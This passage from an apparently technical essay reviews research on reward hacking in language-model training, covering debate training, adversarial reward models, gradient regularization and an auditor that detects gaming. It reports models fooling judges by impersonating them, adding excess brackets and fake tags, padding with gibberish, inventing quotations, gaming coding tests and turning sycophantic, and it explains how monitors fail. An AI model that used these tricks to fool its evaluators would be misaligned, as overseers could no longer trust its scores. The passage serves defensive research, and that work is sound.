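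A more serious limit is that designers often care about things they can't check. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. If its owner values three rooms equally, a reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. In this example, the designer can safely leave rooms out of the reward only if their combined value is no greater than the value of any single room it includes.

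Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the more realistic case of a coding agent that should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests. Rewarding only passed tests leaves out maintainability. Similarly, in an adversarial game, a program can reject "Paris" but usually can't determine whether a wrong answer is useful for the defender to study, so the designer still needs a judge.

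### Keep an independent measure out of training

Moya and colleagues proved that designers can't detect every kind of undeserved reward from the training record alone, so they need some information from outside it. An experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows why this information matters. In the run with only a judge, they kept the stored answers out of training and used them to measure accuracy. They also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The reward kept rising while both accuracy and the correlation fell. A designer who could see only the reward would have kept training past the best version of the model.

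Reading the outputs would also have helped. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Where there are no stored answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. But a powerful judge can also be fooled. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker trained to write poor responses that get high scores from reward models (networks trained on human preferences to score outputs). Human judges confirmed that 83% of its attacks on a 70-billion-parameter reward model had succeeded. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model confirmed only 24%, apparently because many of the poor responses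 fooled it too.

Designers can also make an independent measure less reliable by adjusting the system to it, as Wahi did when tuning a judge on 15 directories. A second set of labelled cases, used once at the end, would show how much of the improvement was real.

### Limit how far the policy is optimized

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the available policies or control the optimization. The usual way to do this is with a KL penalty, but in the worked example of the imperfect judge, a penalty strong enough to keep the exploit rare would also have limited genuine learning.

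Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by restricting the *kind* of solution that training finds. They start from the idea that a judge's mistakes often form narrow peaks. If a wrong answer earns a high score only with one odd arrangement of brackets, a small change to the answer loses the score. Their method, *gradient regularization*, steers training away from such peaks. The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the model's weights change, and training maximizes

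$$\tilde J(\phi) - c\,\lVert\nabla_\phi \tilde J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the strength of the penalty.

The software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to reduce the steepness. An update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which hardly matters because writing the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

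The theoretical argument is that the penalty favours flat regions of the reward, where small changes to the weights make little difference. In such regions, two similar outputs seldom get very different rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar outputs, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error, so avoiding jumps means avoiding these errors. The proof assumes a sensible measure of the distance between outputs, and it assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text doesn't do.

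Ackermann and colleagues tested the method by training two Qwen models on school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table compares the resulting accuracy on test problems with the accuracy from training on a rule-based reward.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
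| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rules, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rules, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage and worked much better than the KL penalty, but the rule-based reward did better than both, even without a penalty. When a correct answer is available, using a program to check responses against it is more effective than giving it to a judge and limiting how far the model can exploit the judge.

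Reaching a flatter region may matter more than staying close to the starting point. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current one, which lets the model drift further over time but also leads it to flatter regions. For a one-billion-parameter model that summarized online posts, the share of summaries preferred to a human-written reference rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. The change made no real difference for the strongest of the four models they tested.

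Gradient regularization doesn't use trusted labels in its updates, although designers still need some measure of success to choose its strength. Its main weakness is that a wrong solution can also be flat. Ackermann and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't observe it. Truth-matching outputs seem a likely case. A judge that rewards "Paris" will also reward "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so the exploit still works after small changes, and the penalty does little to move the attacker away from it. The method is designed to prevent narrow exploits, such as a trick with brackets. Comparing outputs with the reference answer is better suited to truth-matching.

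### Let the judge improve as the attacker does

A fixed judge's errors don't change, so an attacker that trains long enough can find them. Instead of keeping the judge fixed, designers can use the errors the attacker finds to improve it.

Bukharin and colleagues do this in rounds. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from a second reward model. The attacker earns

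$$r = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above the average for ordinary responses,}\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is large enough that the second case always earns less. The attacker therefore looks for responses that only the first model rates highly. The researchers add about 1,000 of these to the training data, labelled as worse than an ordinary response, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

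The attacks exposed different faults in different reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Language models trained with the improved reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began gaming the reward. But their best performance was only slightly higher, and the process took about three times as much computing as standard training.

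The second reward model acts as the validity check. With $\lambda=10$, gibberish that scores 1 from the first model and −2 from the second gets a reward of 21, while an excellent response that scores 2 from both gets −18, so the attacker isn't rewarded for writing something good. The check fails when the second model wrongly scores an excellent response at −2, because that response gets a reward of 22. It then enters the training data as a bad example, and the new reward model learns to reject good work.

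These labels are not checked against human judgments or stored answers, so their accuracy depends on whether disagreement between the models indicates low quality. In one test, the correlation between disagreement and a trusted quality score was −0.05 for ordinary responses but −0.70 for the attacker's. Only large disagreements are therefore informative, so the researchers discard responses without unusually large disagreement. This method still misses errors that both models share.

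Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector to watch for gaming. Their attacker, the Hacker, tries to get high scores without being caught. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward

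$$r = R\cdot A^k,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average of 0.89 and gaming responses 0.21. With $k=2$, a genuine response at that level would keep 79% of its reward and a gaming response 4%.

On programming tasks, ordinary training raised the share of a Llama model's solutions that gamed the tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. The share was 18.4% with the Auditor and 36.4% with the method of Bukharin and colleagues. With the Auditor, the model also solved slightly more tasks, 38.4% instead of 37.1%. The gaming rates depend on GPT-4's classification of the programs. The rate of sycophancy, which means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, rose from 34.1% before training to 67.6% after ordinary training, but only to 36.4% with the Auditor.

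The Auditor needs some trustworthy labels. Its genuine examples are responses that people preferred and that also passed a check against the true measure for the task. Its examples of gaming come from the Hacker and are collected without human labels. The software selects responses that score higher than the preferred response but whose activations differ from those of the rejected response in an unusual direction.

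The Hacker can also earn reward without gaming anything, since a good response gets a high score and doesn't look suspicious. Beigi and colleagues got a yield of verified exploits of 0.44 when they trained the Hacker on the product of the score and the Auditor's estimate, compared with 0.71 under their usual formula, which adds a multiple of $\log A$ to the score. They explain that the product drew the Hacker towards ordinary good answers, much as the capital of France game drew an attacker towards "Paris".

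The Auditor's accuracy is unclear. Beigi and colleagues report that on programming tasks it misclassified 5.6% of one class of response and 5.2% of the other. They also report an AUC of 0.84, meaning an 84% chance that it ranks a random genuine response above a random gaming one. The error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.89, so the two results can't come from the same responses. The Auditor also recognises mainly the kinds of gaming it has seen. When the researchers trained it on programming and tested it on another kind of task, or the reverse, its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

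### Debate training

Kenton and colleagues also keep their judge fixed, but they add a critic that learns to help it. A Gemini model acts as the generator and solves a mathematics problem. The same model, instructed to act as the critic, then argues that the solution is wrong. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. These votes determine the rewards, without any use of the stored answers. If six votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

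With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, recovering about 45% of the gap between the judge alone (72.6%) and the stored answers (77.3%). The gain in peak accuracy is only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Designers without stored answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall as training continues.

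The critic had to keep learning for this to work. In preliminary tests, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions without a critic led to faster gaming.

Debate also moved some of the gaming from the generator to the critic. Without a limit on length, the critic won almost every round with long arguments that swayed the judge, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers stopped this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a fixed limit of at most 150 words. The critic still used bold text and quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations. Letting the generator reply to the critique restored most of the lost accuracy.

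Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some dishonesty from the critic, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer. They worry more that the word limit prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors. This limit is a crude rule that makes a learned judge usable. The system also replaces the generator's reward with a negative value if its solution has no clearly marked final answer.

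In another experiment, the researchers told the generator to give wrong final answers. It did at first, but training rewarded solutions that the judge rated as correct, and the generator soon stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. That was a good outcome in this experiment, but in a game where the attacker is supposed to be wrong, the same process leads it to give correct answers. A more strongly worded instruction is unlikely to prevent this.

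Training can be difficult even with trusted labels. Kenton and colleagues used the stored answers to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge is too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

It's not clear how far these results extend beyond one family of models and one kind of problem. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. On tasks without clear answers, a judge may have even more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

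### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

Once a monitor, auditor or critic affects the reward, it and the judge together are just another proxy. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to this proxy too, and training will favor outputs that satisfy both parts. This happened when Zhou required three judges to agree. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. They propose debate for this purpose, but their own critic learned to game the judge.

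Beigi and colleagues argue that an imperfect monitor is enough if it makes genuine improvement more rewarding than gaming. In their tests, genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward and gaming responses kept about 6%. In the worked example, these rates would lower the honest average from 0.22 to about 0.18 and the exploit's from 0.60 to about 0.04, so honest attempts would earn more. But the 6% is an average over the exploits that the Auditor was tested on. Training would still favour an exploit that the Auditor misses completely, because it would earn the full 0.60.

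Exact checks are less vulnerable to the objection. A learned monitor can have errors anywhere, and nobody can list them in advance. A comparison with a reference answer also becomes part of the reward, but it can fail only if the stored answer is wrong or the program misreads an answer, and engineers can look for both faults directly. The objection still applies to everything the comparison doesn't test, such as whether a wrong answer is convincing.

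Training the monitor on each new exploit works only if something reliable identifies the exploit. The attacker can get as many verdicts as the computing budget allows, while the monitor learns what counts as a real success from a limited supply of trusted labels. Without new trusted labels, both can keep improving by their own measures while drifting away from what the designer wanted. Games with stored answers avoid this shortage because a program can label each new attack as true or false.

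Designers can also keep a monitor out of the reward, as with Zhou's hidden anchor, so that the attacker gains nothing by fooling it. But the monitor then can't correct the attacker's behaviour, and if designers later add it to the reward for that purpose, they need a new independent measure.
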